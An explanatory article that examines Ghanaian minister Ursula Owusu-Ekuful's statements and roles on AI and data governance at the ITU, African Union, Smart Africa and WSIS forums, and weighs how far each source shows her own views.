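# Ursula Owusu-Ekuful on AI governance for Africa in international and continental forums

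## Who Ursula Owusu-Ekuful is and what the forums can decide

Ursula Owusu-Ekuful is a Ghanaian lawyer and politician who was Ghana's minister for communications, later communications and digitalisation, from February 2017 to January 2025. As minister, she spoke for Ghana at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology, and at meetings of the United Nations, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on common digital policy. During those years, governments began writing common texts on artificial intelligence, including the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and the UN's Global Digital Compact, both from 2024. Owusu-Ekuful's own remarks on AI are few and short, and she usually mentions it as one item in a list of technologies. How significant these remarks are depends on whose words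 a document records and what the forum had the power to decide.

### Career and international posts

Owusu-Ekuful joined the Ghana Bar in 1990. She later ran WESTEL, the country's second national telecoms operator, and worked as managing consultant of a firm advising on law, governance and gender, according to the Broadband Commission's *H.E. Mrs. Ursula Owusu-Ekuful*. In January 2013 she entered parliament for the New Patriotic Party as the first member for Ablekuma West, a new constituency in Greater Accra, and held the seat until January 2025. Her ministry's remit included telecoms infrastructure, national cyber security, the digitisation of the economy and online government services, according to Bussemaker (2019) in *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful*.

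Her international posts are known mostly from speaker biographies, which contain careless errors. The Catholic Relief Services' *Press Conference Speakers* (2024) and One Giant Leap's *H.E. Mrs. Ursula Owusu-Ekuful* both wrongly list her as member of parliament for Ablekuma Central, but they match almost word for word, so they count as one source. ITU's *Ursula OWUFU-EKUFUL* misspells her surname and gives her constituency as Ablekuma South, while ITU's *Her Excellency Ms Ursula Owusu-Ekuful (MP)* gives the correct constituency.

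The organisations' records confirm her posts, but not every detail in the biographies. The African Union and European Union Digital Economy Task Force, launched in December 2018, named her in its report as co-chair with Pierre Guislain, a vice-president of the African Development Bank. The Broadband Commission, an international body that promotes broadband access, confirms her membership but gives no starting date, so only the biographies support "since 2019". For Partner2Connect, a coalition through which the ITU gathers pledges to bring people online, ITU's *Closing Session* (2022) lists her as a "Focus Area Leader" at an event in Kigali on 9 June 2022 but does not name the area. The biographies give it as "Connecting people everywhere", the first of the coalition's four areas in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2021* (2021). The other three are empowering communities, building digital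 ecosystems and incentivising investment. The ITU's list of statements from its December 2021 policy forum on new technologies confirms that she chaired the forum.

All of the standing posts, then, were about getting people connected and building a digital economy. None was an AI post.

### AI governance and data sovereignty

AI governance means the laws, technical standards, institutions and company practices that determine who may build and use AI systems, under what conditions, and who is responsible when a system causes harm. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, store, share and use data, and how. Data sovereignty is the claim that a country should control data about its own people and institutions, including where that data is kept and which country's law applies to it.

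In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Accra keeps its patient records and chest scans with a cloud company whose servers are abroad. A software firm gets access to the scans, trains a system on them to detect tuberculosis, and sells that system to hospitals in Ghana. Data governance covers whether the patients agreed to this use of their scans and whether the hospital had any right to allow it. Data sovereignty becomes an issue when a Ghanaian regulator orders the cloud company to delete the records but a foreign court decides whether it must comply, or when the health ministry asks why it is paying for a product made from its own patients' scans. AI governance covers whether anyone tested the diagnostic system on Ghanaian patients before the sale, whether a doctor can overrule it, and who is liable for a missed diagnosis.

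A law requiring the hospital to keep its records in Ghana (data localisation) would deal with part of this. The EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, considers local storage and processing crucial for Africa's digital sovereignty, and notes that the continent has a fifth of the world's people but generates less than 1% of global data. It also warns that overly restrictive localisation could fragment African markets. ECDPM, a think tank on relations between Europe and Africa, sees this happening already, as some governments that share the African Union's vision of moving data across borders restrict the flow at home.

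Scans pooled from Accra, Lagos and Nairobi will probably give the hospital's system more unusual cases to learn from than scans from Accra alone, but strict localisation in all three countries would make pooling difficult. Storing the data in Accra also gives Ghana little control over it if a foreign company runs the server and answers to a foreign government.

### What the Task Force recommended

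The Digital Economy Task Force tended to favour the free movement of data, some years before AI became a regular subject of African Union texts. Its members came from governments, development banks, telecoms and software companies and international agencies. They first met in Vienna in December 2018, at the forum covered in the European Commission's *EUAfrica High Level Forum "Taking cooperation to the digital age"* (2018). The members included Lacina Koné, director general of Smart Africa, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran the ITU's development bureau and has since become the ITU's secretary-general. Owusu-Ekuful had therefore worked with senior people from both organisations before she gave most of her speeches on AI and data there.

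Most of the report deals with broadband, skills, finance for start-ups and online public services. The AU-EU Digital Economy Task Force included "free flow of data" among its eleven principles. It recommended building privacy and data protection into online services from the design stage, with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the model, and strongly enforcing data protection law. It wanted to integrate African data markets through common standards and open-source software, with strong security. It proposed that Europe and Africa cooperate on data, starting from the work of an EU expert group on how businesses share data with governments. Open-data policies would let local firms build new businesses on the results.

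The technologies covered in the recommendations are digital identity, electronic signatures, linked public registers and mobile money. AI does not appear in this overview edition. The European Commission published it alongside a longer final report on its page for the *New Africa-Europe Digital Economy Partnership* (2019).

Under rules like these, the Accra scans could go abroad if legal protection went with them. The GDPR generally allows personal data to leave Europe under certain conditions. That protection would help the patients, but it would do little about the health ministry's complaint about paying for the finished product, because data protection law gives rights to individuals and has no mechanism for sharing the value of a trained system with a country.

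The model may also not work where regulators are weak. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, points out that many African data protection authorities lack the resources and autonomy to do their job, and it leaves open whether an EU framework suits Africa. The Task Force listed inadequate enforcement capacity among the obstacles and proposed training programmes, but training would not make a regulator independent.

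It is uncertain how much of this is Owusu-Ekuful's own view. The report carries a notice that members support the overall framework but "do not necessarily agree with every single statement". She formally adopted it with the EU commissioners Mariya Gabriel and Neven Mimica in Bucharest in June 2019. In the accompanying release, which survives as eTrade for all's *Africa-Europe Alliance*, she said it would guide cooperation between the continents and "support the ambition of a Single African Digital Market". She therefore endorsed the single market personally, but she endorsed the GDPR model and the free-flow principle only by signing the report as co-chair, which is weaker evidence of her own view.

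### What each forum can decide

Very little of what these forums adopt on AI binds governments. The ITU has binding treaties, but they cover the organisation itself, the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. Its highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. The 2026 conference, in Doha in November, had the task of electing the union's leaders and deciding its strategic and financial plans, Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reported. According to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), 179 member states took part, and the outcomes, which include agreements on AI, determine the ITU's work programmes.

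ITU resolutions set work programmes for the organisation's staff but do not change Ghana's law. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, in which the secretary-general accounts to the Council for the organisation's AI activities, cites as authority a resolution of the 2022 Plenipotentiary and one from the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which directs the work on technical standards. Those standards are voluntary until a government writes one into law or a buyer writes it into a contract.

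ITU development conferences work in a similar way. The 2025 conference in Baku adopted a declaration, resolutions and regional initiatives for Africa, but the initiatives need partners and money to become projects, according to the ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025).

ITU policy forums have less power still. The ITU's Resolution 2 bars them from producing "prescriptive regulatory outcomes". They write reports and adopt Opinions, which are non-binding texts agreed by consensus for governments and other members to consider. An Opinion can still matter if a later conference takes up its wording. The 2026 forum in Nassau adopted its Opinions two months before the Plenipotentiary Conference, and IT-Online (2026) described the Opinions as helping to build consensus for that conference.

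The WSIS Forum is the yearly UN meeting that follows up on the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005. It hosts speeches, workshops and project launches. The 2026 forum and the AI for Good summit together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). A minister can use a speech there to state a position, but the speech doesn't commit any other government.

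Smart Africa works by developing common policies and making agreements with partners. *Global Gateway*, from the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), describes a recent agreement with the EU that covers secure networks, online government services and exploring the potential of AI. Member countries still have to legislate for a policy to become law.

The African Union is the only body in this group that can, on paper, bind states on almost any subject. An older edition of its *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* defines the forms that decisions by its Assembly of heads of state can take. Regulations apply in all member states. Directives bind states to an objective but let them choose how to meet it. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions "are not binding" and serve to guide and harmonise views. A state that ignores a regulation or directive faces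 sanctions.

Texts usually reach the Assembly from committees of ministers. For example, a committee of justice ministers adopted twenty draft legal instruments and recommended that the Executive Council, which is made up of ministers, and the Assembly consider them. The African Union's list of these instruments includes draft rules for the committee on communication and ICT, which handles digital policy. If the Executive Council has agreed on an item, the Assembly can adopt it without discussion.

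The Continental AI Strategy went through ministers and then the Executive Council, but it is neither a regulation nor a directive. Before it was adopted, ECDPM (2022) argued that the African Union and its members would have to "move beyond simply adopting digital strategies" if they wanted to control their digital future.

The UN General Assembly can decide the UN's budget and internal affairs, but it can only make recommendations on policy, including in the Global Digital Compact.

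A minister at these forums can propose wording, trade support with other delegations and, where the rule is consensus, hold up a text. Seats on governing bodies also matter, and Owusu-Ekuful signed the appeal in which the Government of Ghana (2022) asked other states to elect it to the ITU Council for 2023 to 2026. The African Union's rules give the Assembly's chairperson duties that are almost all procedural, such as opening and closing sessions, guiding the proceedings, putting matters to a vote and ruling on points of order. A skilled chair can help delegations reach an agreement they would otherwise have missed, but cannot write a personal opinion into a text that every delegation has to accept.

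### What counts as evidence of her views

The best evidence is a text under her own name or a full transcript. *Connectivity in Ghana* (Owusu-Ekuful, 2022) is one such text, a short contribution to a Broadband Commission report about a 155 million euro programme to build 2,016 rural network sites. It still calls for some caution, because officials often draft what ministers sign and a minister speaks for a cabinet. It shows what Owusu-Ekuful was willing to say in public for Ghana.

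Press releases are weaker evidence, and their quotations deserve more trust than the sentences around them. In June 2022 Ghana's telecoms regulator, the National Communications Authority, issued *Minister for Communications and Digitalisation Calls for the Promotion of the Partner2Connect* (2022). It quotes Owusu-Ekuful asking the ITU's development bureau to promote the programme to find new resources and partners. The much bigger claim, that Partner2Connect is the gateway to solving most of the challenges countries face, appears outside the quotation marks and may be partly the press officer's.

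A statement that an official reads on a minister's behalf is good evidence of the ministry's position but poor evidence of the minister's own phrasing or priorities. A text that a forum adopts is evidence of what all the delegations could accept. If Owusu-Ekuful chaired the meeting, she presided over the agreement, but evidence of her own view has to come from what she said separately.

Owusu-Ekuful's speeches can also be confused with those of Samuel Nartey George, who succeeded her after the change of government in January 2025. Ghana's Ministry of Communications lists both ministers' speeches on the same web page, including remarks George made at a consultation on Ghana's national AI strategy on 15 April 2025.

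## Chairing the ITU policy forum on new technologies, December 2021

In December 2021 Owusu-Ekuful chaired the sixth World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum (WTPF-21), which the ITU held online over three days. The forum adopted five Opinions, all of which mention AI, but experts had settled almost all of the wording before she took the chair.

### How the forum worked

The ITU had held five of these forums between 1996 and 2013, and its 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference decided to hold another. In 2019 the ITU Council chose the theme, "policies for mobilizing new and emerging telecommunications/ICTs for sustainable development" (ICTs are information and communication technologies). The subjects it listed for consideration under this theme were AI, the Internet of Things (sensors and everyday objects that send data over a network), 5G, big data and "OTTs" (services such as WhatsApp that reach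 customers over the internet).

Over 170 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society prepared five draft Opinions and a background report in the secretary-general's name. According to ITU's *Report by the Chairman* (2021), they met seven times between September 2019 and November 2021 under Fabio Bigi of Italy, and worked through more than 70 written contributions. Delegates could edit the five drafts in December but, according to the same report, could not consider any new draft Opinion that had not come up during the preparation.

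More than 400 delegates attended, from 94 member states and 42 "sector members", which are companies and other organisations that belong to the ITU. According to the live transcript, ITU's *World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Form* (2021), the secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, proposed Owusu-Ekuful as chair after consulting the membership, and nobody objected. Zhao said that she had accepted as soon as he contacted her.

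Three working groups, chaired by delegates from Brazil, Poland and South Africa, then spent a day and a half on the drafts. Owusu-Ekuful presented the results to the full forum and invited it to adopt them. The forum did not vote, and ITU staff had told delegates at the start that silence would count as agreement.

### What Owusu-Ekuful argued

Before the forum, Owusu-Ekuful argued in ITU News' *Digital transformation from conversation to consensus* (2021) that emerging technologies could help to end hunger, reduce poverty and combat climate change, but only if everyone could use them. The number of internet users had grown by more than 10 per cent in the first year of the pandemic, yet almost 3 billion people had never been online. She wanted networks extended to places without them. She also wanted more content in local languages, especially government services, because people with a signal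 may otherwise have no reason to use it. She did not apply this point to AI, but it is relevant there too, because language models have less text to train on in languages that are little used online.

"All stakeholders need a seat at this table," Owusu-Ekuful told the interviewer. She said companies would have to invest in the technology and governments would have to create the conditions for that investment. She praised the forum for letting everyone meet "as equal partners" and decide by consensus.

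AI comes up once in the interview, in a list of the technologies that the drafts covered. She added that progress would come from a mix of technologies rather than any single one. AI does not appear in the official text of her opening speech (Owusu-Ekuful, 2021). She dedicated the forum's work to "the digitally excluded" and said she believed "new and emerging technologies" could reduce poverty, improve schooling and health, and help young people who had no hope of a lasting job. In both the interview and the speech, she warned that people would go without the technology but did not mention any harm it might do.

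Parts of the interview follow the ITU's wording closely. Owusu-Ekuful said technology could transform education, healthcare, finance, mobility, agriculture, energy and accessibility. The secretary-general's report lists the same seven fields in the same order, in a paragraph about AI alone that was already in a 2019 draft. Her sentence on what governments should do to attract investment is also nearly identical to one in the report. She or her staff were probably working from an ITU briefing. The interview is therefore good evidence of what she was willing to say as chair, but weaker evidence of what she would have chosen to say about AI.

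### AI in Opinion 4

Opinion 4 deals most directly with AI. According to its title, it covers new technologies and services that make it easier to use telecommunications and ICTs for sustainable development. It is laid out like a UN resolution, with earlier texts first, followed by points the forum recognises, the forum's views, and invitations to act.

The delegates recognised that AI, 5G and the other listed technologies could speed up the move to a digital economy, and that developing countries "are at the highest risk of being left behind" as countries take advantage of this. In the next paragraph, the only one in the five Opinions to single out AI, they agreed that responsible development and use of these technologies, "particularly AI", could help innovation and help deal with policy problems. They also agreed that those who develop and use the technologies should take part in policy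 discussions, "including on accountability". They did not define responsible use or settle who should be accountable to whom.

The forum called for policy at national, regional and international level, "with the full involvement of stakeholders from countries, especially from developing countries". Stakeholders here include companies, universities and civil society as well as ministries. The forum also listed security, reliability, inclusiveness, transparency and compatibility between systems as problems that might need joint work.

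The invitations in Opinion 4 are softer than those in the other four Opinions, each of which lists requests to governments alone. In Opinion 4 the forum addressed governments, companies and everyone else together, so no one has a particular duty. One invitation is to encourage participation from developing countries, especially the least developed countries, landlocked countries and small island states. Ghana belongs to none of those three groups. The forum did not say who would pay for anyone to attend.

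Opinion 4 would be of little practical use to the Accra hospital whose chest scans trained a tuberculosis system. The health ministry could quote it when asking the software firm for transparency, but the opinion does not cover testing the system on Ghanaian patients, liability for a missed diagnosis or payment for the scans.

The working group had one hour on 17 December for both Opinion 4 and the Opinion on skills. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, had filed the only written comments on Opinion 4, and its delegates said they supported the draft. The group endorsed it "in its unaltered form". The adopted text matches the experts' version in ITU's *Draft Opinion 1* (2021), which compiles all five drafts with the proposed edits. The quick agreement may mean that delegates were satisfied, or that the text was too general to be worth disputing.

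### What Ghana proposed

On 2 December 2021, Ghana filed joint papers with Burkina Faso, Kenya and Uganda proposing changes to draft Opinion 1, on the conditions for investment, and draft Opinion 3, on skills. The papers give the position of the four governments, and Owusu-Ekuful's name is not on them. The chairman's report lists no written proposal from Ghana on Opinion 4.

Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda's *Contribution on Mobilizing New Solutions for Connectivity and Draft Opinion 1* (2021) proposes five wording changes. The main dispute was over "complementary access solutions", the experts' term for ways of getting people online beyond the usual commercial networks. Internet Society (2021) wanted to give the term more prominence and to add community networks, which local people build and run themselves, as an example. The four governments found it unclear what such networks would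 complement, and argued that who owns and operates a network is a national matter, subject to national law. They wanted the term shortened to "connectivity solutions". The delegates compromised on "complementary connectivity solutions" and did not add community networks.

The four governments got most of what they asked for on three smaller points. They corrected a clumsy phrase about progress on the UN's development goals, shortened a paragraph on local entrepreneurship, and cut back a paragraph asking companies to design services with women, older people, people with disabilities and other groups. The final version asks all stakeholders to develop services for "diverse population needs", although those groups still appear elsewhere in the Opinion.

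Their fifth proposal is harder to interpret. The experts had wanted governments and others to consult all stakeholders so that national policy would reflect their needs. The four governments asked to change this paragraph to "on an enabling policy environment in accordance with national laws", which is ambiguous because it has no verb. ITU staff thought it was meant to replace the duty to consult, but the governments may have meant to add it to that duty. If the staff were right, Ghana was asking to remove a consultation clause in the same weeks that its minister was calling for a seat for everyone. The delegates kept the clause and addressed it to governments, but changed "all stakeholders" to "relevant stakeholders". They did not add the reference to national laws.

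*Contribution on the Role of Ditigial Literacy in Consumer Empowerment and Protection* (2021), the paper on skills by Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, comes closer to data governance. The four governments argued that consumers have little bargaining power and should have a right to privacy and data protection. They proposed citing a UN resolution on consumer protection, adding a sentence on how digital literacy protects people online, and running campaigns to teach consumers their rights, including privacy.

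The forum accepted all three ideas, but it replaced the words "rights" and "privacy" in the campaign clause with "protection of personally identifiable information". The experts had been unable to choose between "privacy" and "personally identifiable information" in their draft of Opinion 2, and the forum chose the second, narrower term there too. For example, a lender's AI system could judge applicants by neighbourhood and shopping habits using data that names nobody, and those applicants might well feel that the lender had invaded their privacy.

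### Whether the ITU should take up AI at all

Opinion 4 passed easily in December partly because the experts had already argued about AI. The Council's theme named AI, but the ITU's mandate is telecommunications and ICTs, and some governments did not want the ITU to go beyond that.

The United States of America (2019), commenting on an early draft of the secretary-general's report, opposed a separate section on AI. It wanted the experts to discuss AI only "through the lens of new and emerging telecommunications/ICTs", for example by asking what networks AI applications need. It also complained that the draft recorded a "consensus" on AI questions when the experts had disagreed. Supporters of a separate section replied that the Council had named AI explicitly, so the forum was entitled to discuss it broadly and in its own section.

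Each side got part of what it wanted, because the final report kept the AI section but narrowed its questions. In the 2019 draft, the experts asked how AI could promote sustainable development. In the 2021 version, all five questions are about AI that helps people use telecommunications and ICTs, and the title of Opinion 4 has a similar limit. Read strictly, this wording excludes the tuberculosis system, which interprets scans and does not improve the network.

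The Internet Society did not oppose the AI text. Its *World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum (WTPF-21)* reports the split over AI without taking a side, and the Society's written comments on Opinion 4 were about connectivity. It objects to the ITU taking over work from bodies in which engineers, companies and civil society decide alongside governments, and it repeated this objection in *Rebuilding Trust* (2026), before that year's Plenipotentiary Conference. The objection is mainly about running the internet, but it would apply to AI wherever the ITU began to duplicate such bodies. Access Partnership's *The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022) reports that government delegates in 2022 were similarly cautious about repeating existing work and overreaching the ITU's mandate.

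Countries like Ghana have good reason to discuss AI at the ITU, where every member state has a seat and a say. Ghana has no comparable position in the companies that build AI systems, and taking part in technical standards bodies requires specialists and travel money. But telecoms ministries know more about networks than about medical software or credit scoring, and a seat is worth less in a forum that cannot bind anyone. Owusu-Ekuful did not take a side in the interview or the speech. She called the forum both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", a description that would have suited either side.

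### How much credit the chair deserves

Owusu-Ekuful deserves little credit for the wording on AI. Experts had agreed Opinion 4 in November, a month before the forum elected her, and nobody changed it afterwards. Roberto Hirayama of Brazil had worked with the experts on the draft Opinions, and Ahmad Reza Sharafat of Iran had led the search for a compromise on terminology. The United Kingdom's *Proposal for the Text of New Draft Opinions for Opinion 1* (2021) illustrates the process. It is a set of edits, sent in August, to a text that Brazil had circulated after informal talks in July.

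She also had little room to reopen the text. At the first session the ITU's deputy secretary-general, Malcolm Johnson, called it delicately balanced and said he hoped the forum would approve it without amendments that might upset the consensus. Owusu-Ekuful told delegates that one draft still had words in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and that she was sure they could resolve them. Later in the session Bigi announced that Hirayama had already got the experts to agree on those words.

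As chair, Owusu-Ekuful ran the plenary sessions, called the speakers, held them to three minutes and put the final texts to the forum. Poor chairing could have lost the agreement. She may also have persuaded delegations in private, which official reports rarely record, but the known disagreements over wording went to working groups that other people chaired. The joint papers are better evidence of Ghana's influence than her chairmanship, because the adopted Opinions contain phrases that Ghana and its partners wrote. She publicly supported Opinion 4 and presided over its adoption.

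### The 2022 report and the 2026 forum

Owusu-Ekuful presented the forum's report to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest on 28 September 2022, according to the Ghanaian outlet Citi Newsroom (2022). The report covered the preparations, the event and the five Opinions. The outlet also reported that the ITU Council and the union's standards and development conferences had applauded the forum's outcomes that year.

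In March 2022, three months after the forum passed Opinion 4 unchanged, governments at the ITU's standards assembly failed to agree on any AI resolution, according to Digital Watch's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022). Their agreement on a general, non-binding text evidently did not extend to one that would direct the ITU's work. The Bucharest conference did pass the ITU's first resolution on AI, but kept it within the existing mandate, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. The Internet Society points out that ITU resolutions can refer to a forum's Opinions, but it is hard to credit the forum with the AI resolution because governments were already proposing such resolutions before Owusu-Ekuful gave her report.

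The next forum, WTPF-26, met in Nassau from 2 to 4 September 2026 and drew over 500 participants. Its five Opinions, listed in ITU's *Seventh World Telecommunication/Information and Communication Technology Policy Forum* (2026), cover digital divides, the environment, resilient networks, space connectivity and innovation. AI is not in their titles or the forum's theme, although it had come first in the Council's list of subjects in 2021. A draft of the secretary-general's report for the ITU mentions AI as background, alongside quantum computing and space technologies. The experts included AI in at least one draft. ITU's *Bridging digital divides, particularly on gender and age* cites a UN resolution on helping countries to build AI capacity. But the forum did not make AI a subject in its own right, and in that sense it went no further than the 2021 forum.

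Ghana again used a joint paper in December 2025, when it commented on the drafts with Kenya, Uganda and six other African states (ITU, *Multicountry contribution*, 2025). By then, a new government had replaced Owusu-Ekuful's.

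## Speeches on AI, data and standards, 2022 to 2024

Owusu-Ekuful's ministry gave its fullest known statement on AI at the WSIS Forum on 1 June 2022, six months after she chaired the ITU's policy forum. She was due to speak, but she was travelling and had technical problems, so the ministry's director of international affairs spoke for her by video link. ITU's *From the Lab to the Real World* (2022) is a rough live transcript of the session, with some garbled passages ("echo space" is probably "ecosystem"). The outline of the ministry's argument is clear enough, but the wording is not Owusu-Ekuful's, and in places it is not the director's either.

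### The WSIS Forum statement

The director said Ghana had spent six years working out how regulation and policy could let people adopt AI without worrying about ethics or privacy. He answered mostly by listing institutions. The Data Protection Commission makes organisations comply with the law on personal data, a second agency oversees the infrastructure that stores government data, and a cybersecurity authority protects that data from intruders.

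He argued that Ghana needed these bodies because digitising public services had produced large amounts of data that officials wanted to analyse. The ministry was therefore setting up a "national data market", in which public institutions would share data, some of it sensitive, under common rules and controlled access. Each institution would have trained data protection staff and manuals to guide them. He wanted them to build in protection from the start instead of "firefighting" after something went wrong.

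He also argued that AI needs clean data, because a system fed inaccurate records could make "dangerous decisions", especially where lives are at stake. He presented Ghana as a provider of such data, but a year later the ministry's own draft AI strategy noted that the country suffers from "a systematic lack of accurate and high quality data collection".

Soumya Swaminathan, then chief scientist of the World Health Organization, had told the same session that medical AI needs representative data as well as accurate records. A tuberculosis system trained on flawless scans from European hospitals could still misread the scans of patients in Accra. Swaminathan wanted researchers to evaluate AI tools as rigorously as new drugs, and asked whether the doctor, the hospital or someone else should be liable for a decision based on such a tool. The director did not discuss testing or liability.

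He wanted to use AI against fraud and corruption in government systems. Stefan Germann, head of the Botnar foundation, had just warned the session about this kind of use. In February 2020, Germann said, a court had made the Dutch government scrap an AI system for detecting welfare fraud, which had targeted poor people. Germann wanted human rights assessments before any such system left the laboratory. Ghana's data market would probably make a similar system easier to build, since it would bring together records from different public bodies. Access controls would not protect people from a harmful use that the government had authorised.

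Even so, the statement went well beyond anything Owusu-Ekuful had said as chair in December 2021. It named privacy and bad decisions as problems and described what Ghana was doing about them.

### The AI resolution in Bucharest

The director hoped that the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which had failed to agree a resolution on AI in 2018, would do so later that year. The conference agreed one, and ITU's *UN technology agency builds common ground on AI, space sustainability, environmental action* (2022) listed "Applying artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for good" among the main decisions when the conference closed on 14 October.

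The resolution is narrower than that description suggests. In ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), governments gave the organisation two tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The first is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including studies and training on how AI can make networks more efficient. The second is to encourage the networks and services that AI systems need to run. The secretary-general must also continue the AI for Good programme and share information and advice, particularly for developing countries.

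In the resolution, governments acknowledged only that AI brings "opportunities and challenges", and noted that UNESCO, the OECD and others were already working on principles and standards. They did not mention privacy, bias, data sharing or liability. Ghana's ministry got the resolution it had hoped for, but most of the ministry's statement was about a different subject. The ITU's tasks clearly cover a phone company in Accra that uses AI to route calls, but not the national data market. They cover the tuberculosis system only in its need for a good network.

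Malcolm Johnson, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, had said at the June session that the ITU had a narrow, technical remit, whereas people at the WSIS Forum could discuss any issue without anyone accusing them of exceeding that remit. It is not known whether Ghana's delegation influenced the resolution's wording.

Gibson reported that at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha in November 2026, governments agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build AI skills. The commitments on security and standards go beyond the tasks set in 2022. The priorities Gibson lists still don't cover how governments should handle personal data.

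### Owusu-Ekuful's own speeches

On 28 February 2022, the eve of the ITU's standards assembly, she gave the keynote at the Global Standards Symposium in Geneva. The speech predated the WSIS Forum and was not about AI, but it contained her most pointed remarks on Africa's place in global rules. "Uncoordinated or deliberately skewed development of any kind can have dire consequences," she said, according to ITU's *Global Standards Symposium calls for cohesive innovation* (2022). She asked for a plan, with deadlines, to develop the standards needed for the UN's development goals.

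Modern Ghana's *Ursula marks Ghana's digitalization agenda high* quotes the speech at greater length. Owusu-Ekuful discussed the standards that investors use to judge a company's environmental and social record. She said Ghana had "decided not to be naïve" about the politics behind them, because Africa had "been marginalized in the creation of similar systems, such as the internet". She proposed that Ghana and its neighbours set up their own platforms and networks.

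The same complaint applies to AI, where African governments buy systems that others have designed, but she does not make that connection in either account. Her two demands also conflict slightly, because separate African platforms could become the uncoordinated development she warned about unless they follow common standards. She seems to have recognised this, since she also said that Ghana must build systems that can link to its neighbours' systems.

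In June 2022 she spoke in Kigali, during the ITU's development conference, at a session on the planned UN Global Digital Compact. The National Communications Authority's *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful Calls on the World to Unite in Addressing Universal Connectivity* (2022) reports that she called for solidarity in getting everyone online. She described it as "a shared responsibility" of governments, companies, civil society and others, and said digital services could save lives in an emergency. The regulator's background note on the Compact mentions accountability for discrimination and people's choices over how others use their data, but attributes no remark on either to her.

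Her policy statement to the Bucharest conference on 27 September was similar. According to MyJoyOnline (2022), Owusu-Ekuful said that mobile money services able to pay one another had brought over 15 million people into digital finance, and that the national identity card, as the only ID for digital transactions, would prevent identity theft and fraud. A fuller MyJoyOnline report adds that a rural telephone project had connected over 3 million people, and that she asked delegates to re-elect Ghana to the ITU Council. Neither report mentions AI. If she left it out, she passed up a chance to argue for the resolution before the conference adopted it.

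Catholic Relief Services' *ICT4D 2024 press conference speaker bios* (2024) lists her 2023 speeches at the Transform Africa Summit, SDG Digital and the Berlin Global Dialogue, but no text of them appears to survive. The Transform Africa Summit programme lists her in two sessions on 27 April, one for women who run digital ministries and one on electronic payments for small traders at land borders. In London that year she again asked for affordable connections, telling B&FT, a Ghanaian business newspaper, that "we can't leave anyone behind".

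At the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, Owusu-Ekuful said that AI, together with telemedicine and blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter), could revolutionise patient care and the management of medical records, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation. She also said that strong "digital ecosystems" would allow better climate modelling and predictive analytics. Predictive analytics often involves AI, though she did not name AI in the sentence the ministry quoted.

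She wanted affordable internet and digital literacy for everyone, particularly in rural and marginalised communities. She also wanted training in digital skills and a more inclusive technology industry, so that innovation "reflects diverse perspectives". This was the closest she came in these speeches to addressing who builds AI. The ministry's account does not mention any technical standard she wanted the assembly to develop, although she had asked for a timetable in Geneva two years earlier.

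### Smart Africa and Ghana's draft AI strategy

Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation did its most detailed work on AI at home. It began holding workshops on a national strategy in March 2022, and the strategy was still unfinished when the director described it at the WSIS Forum. The *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) draws on about 40 interviews and four workshops with public bodies. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, ran the process with support from Smart Africa and FAIR Forward, a German development project.

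Smart Africa's influence is visible in the strategy's eight pillars, which, as the strategy notes, overlap with those in the alliance's AI blueprint for Africa. The pillars cover education, jobs for young people, infrastructure, data, the AI community, adoption in industry, research and the public sector. On data, the strategy recommends enforcing existing rules, clarifying privacy and data-sharing agreements, issuing guidance on safe and ethical AI, and opening more government data. It also recommends that Ghana apply to join regional and international bodies on AI governance.

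They discussed risks that Owusu-Ekuful barely mentioned in her speeches, warning that models built abroad may not fit Ghana and that AI can help a state watch its citizens. They proposed setting up an independent Responsible AI Office within a year to carry out the strategy and monitor progress.

The strategy's acknowledgements thank Owusu-Ekuful for "being a guiding light, providing resources, and championing Ghana's artificial intelligence initiatives". Such thanks to a minister are routine, and the president and vice-president are thanked too. This is evidence that she backed the project, but it isn't enough to attribute the contents to her. The strategy's legal standing is also doubtful. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as enacted in October 2023, but her successor was still consulting on a national AI strategy in April 2025.

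In the WSIS statement, the director had presented the Data Protection Commission as a safeguard, but the commission also led the strategy work on the ministry's behalf. Although a regulator can usefully advise on AI policy, this one was helping a ministry promote AI and share public data while also having to police how public bodies, including that ministry, used personal data.

The director also said that Smart Africa was helping to develop a regional data governance strategy for all African countries. It is hard to tell from the transcript how far this work had progressed or what Ghana was contributing. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy came two years later.

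### Protecting data and keeping it in the country

Protecting data means controlling who can read, change or use it, which is separate from where it is stored. A hospital could comply with a localisation law by storing its records on a badly secured server in Accra, or protect them well on a server in Dublin.

Owusu-Ekuful spoke about national rules for protecting data when she opened a workshop in Accra on a draft framework for data centres and cloud computing. Ghana's National Information Technology Agency organised the workshop with Smart Africa. In an undated report, MyJoyOnline quotes her asking for rules on "Data in Transit, Data at Rest and Data in Use", so that all of it would be secure and properly stored. These are standard computer security terms for three stages of handling data, each of which needs its own safeguards wherever the server is. For example, a chest scan is at rest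 on a hospital's server, in transit while the hospital sends it to a software firm, and in use while the firm trains its system on it.

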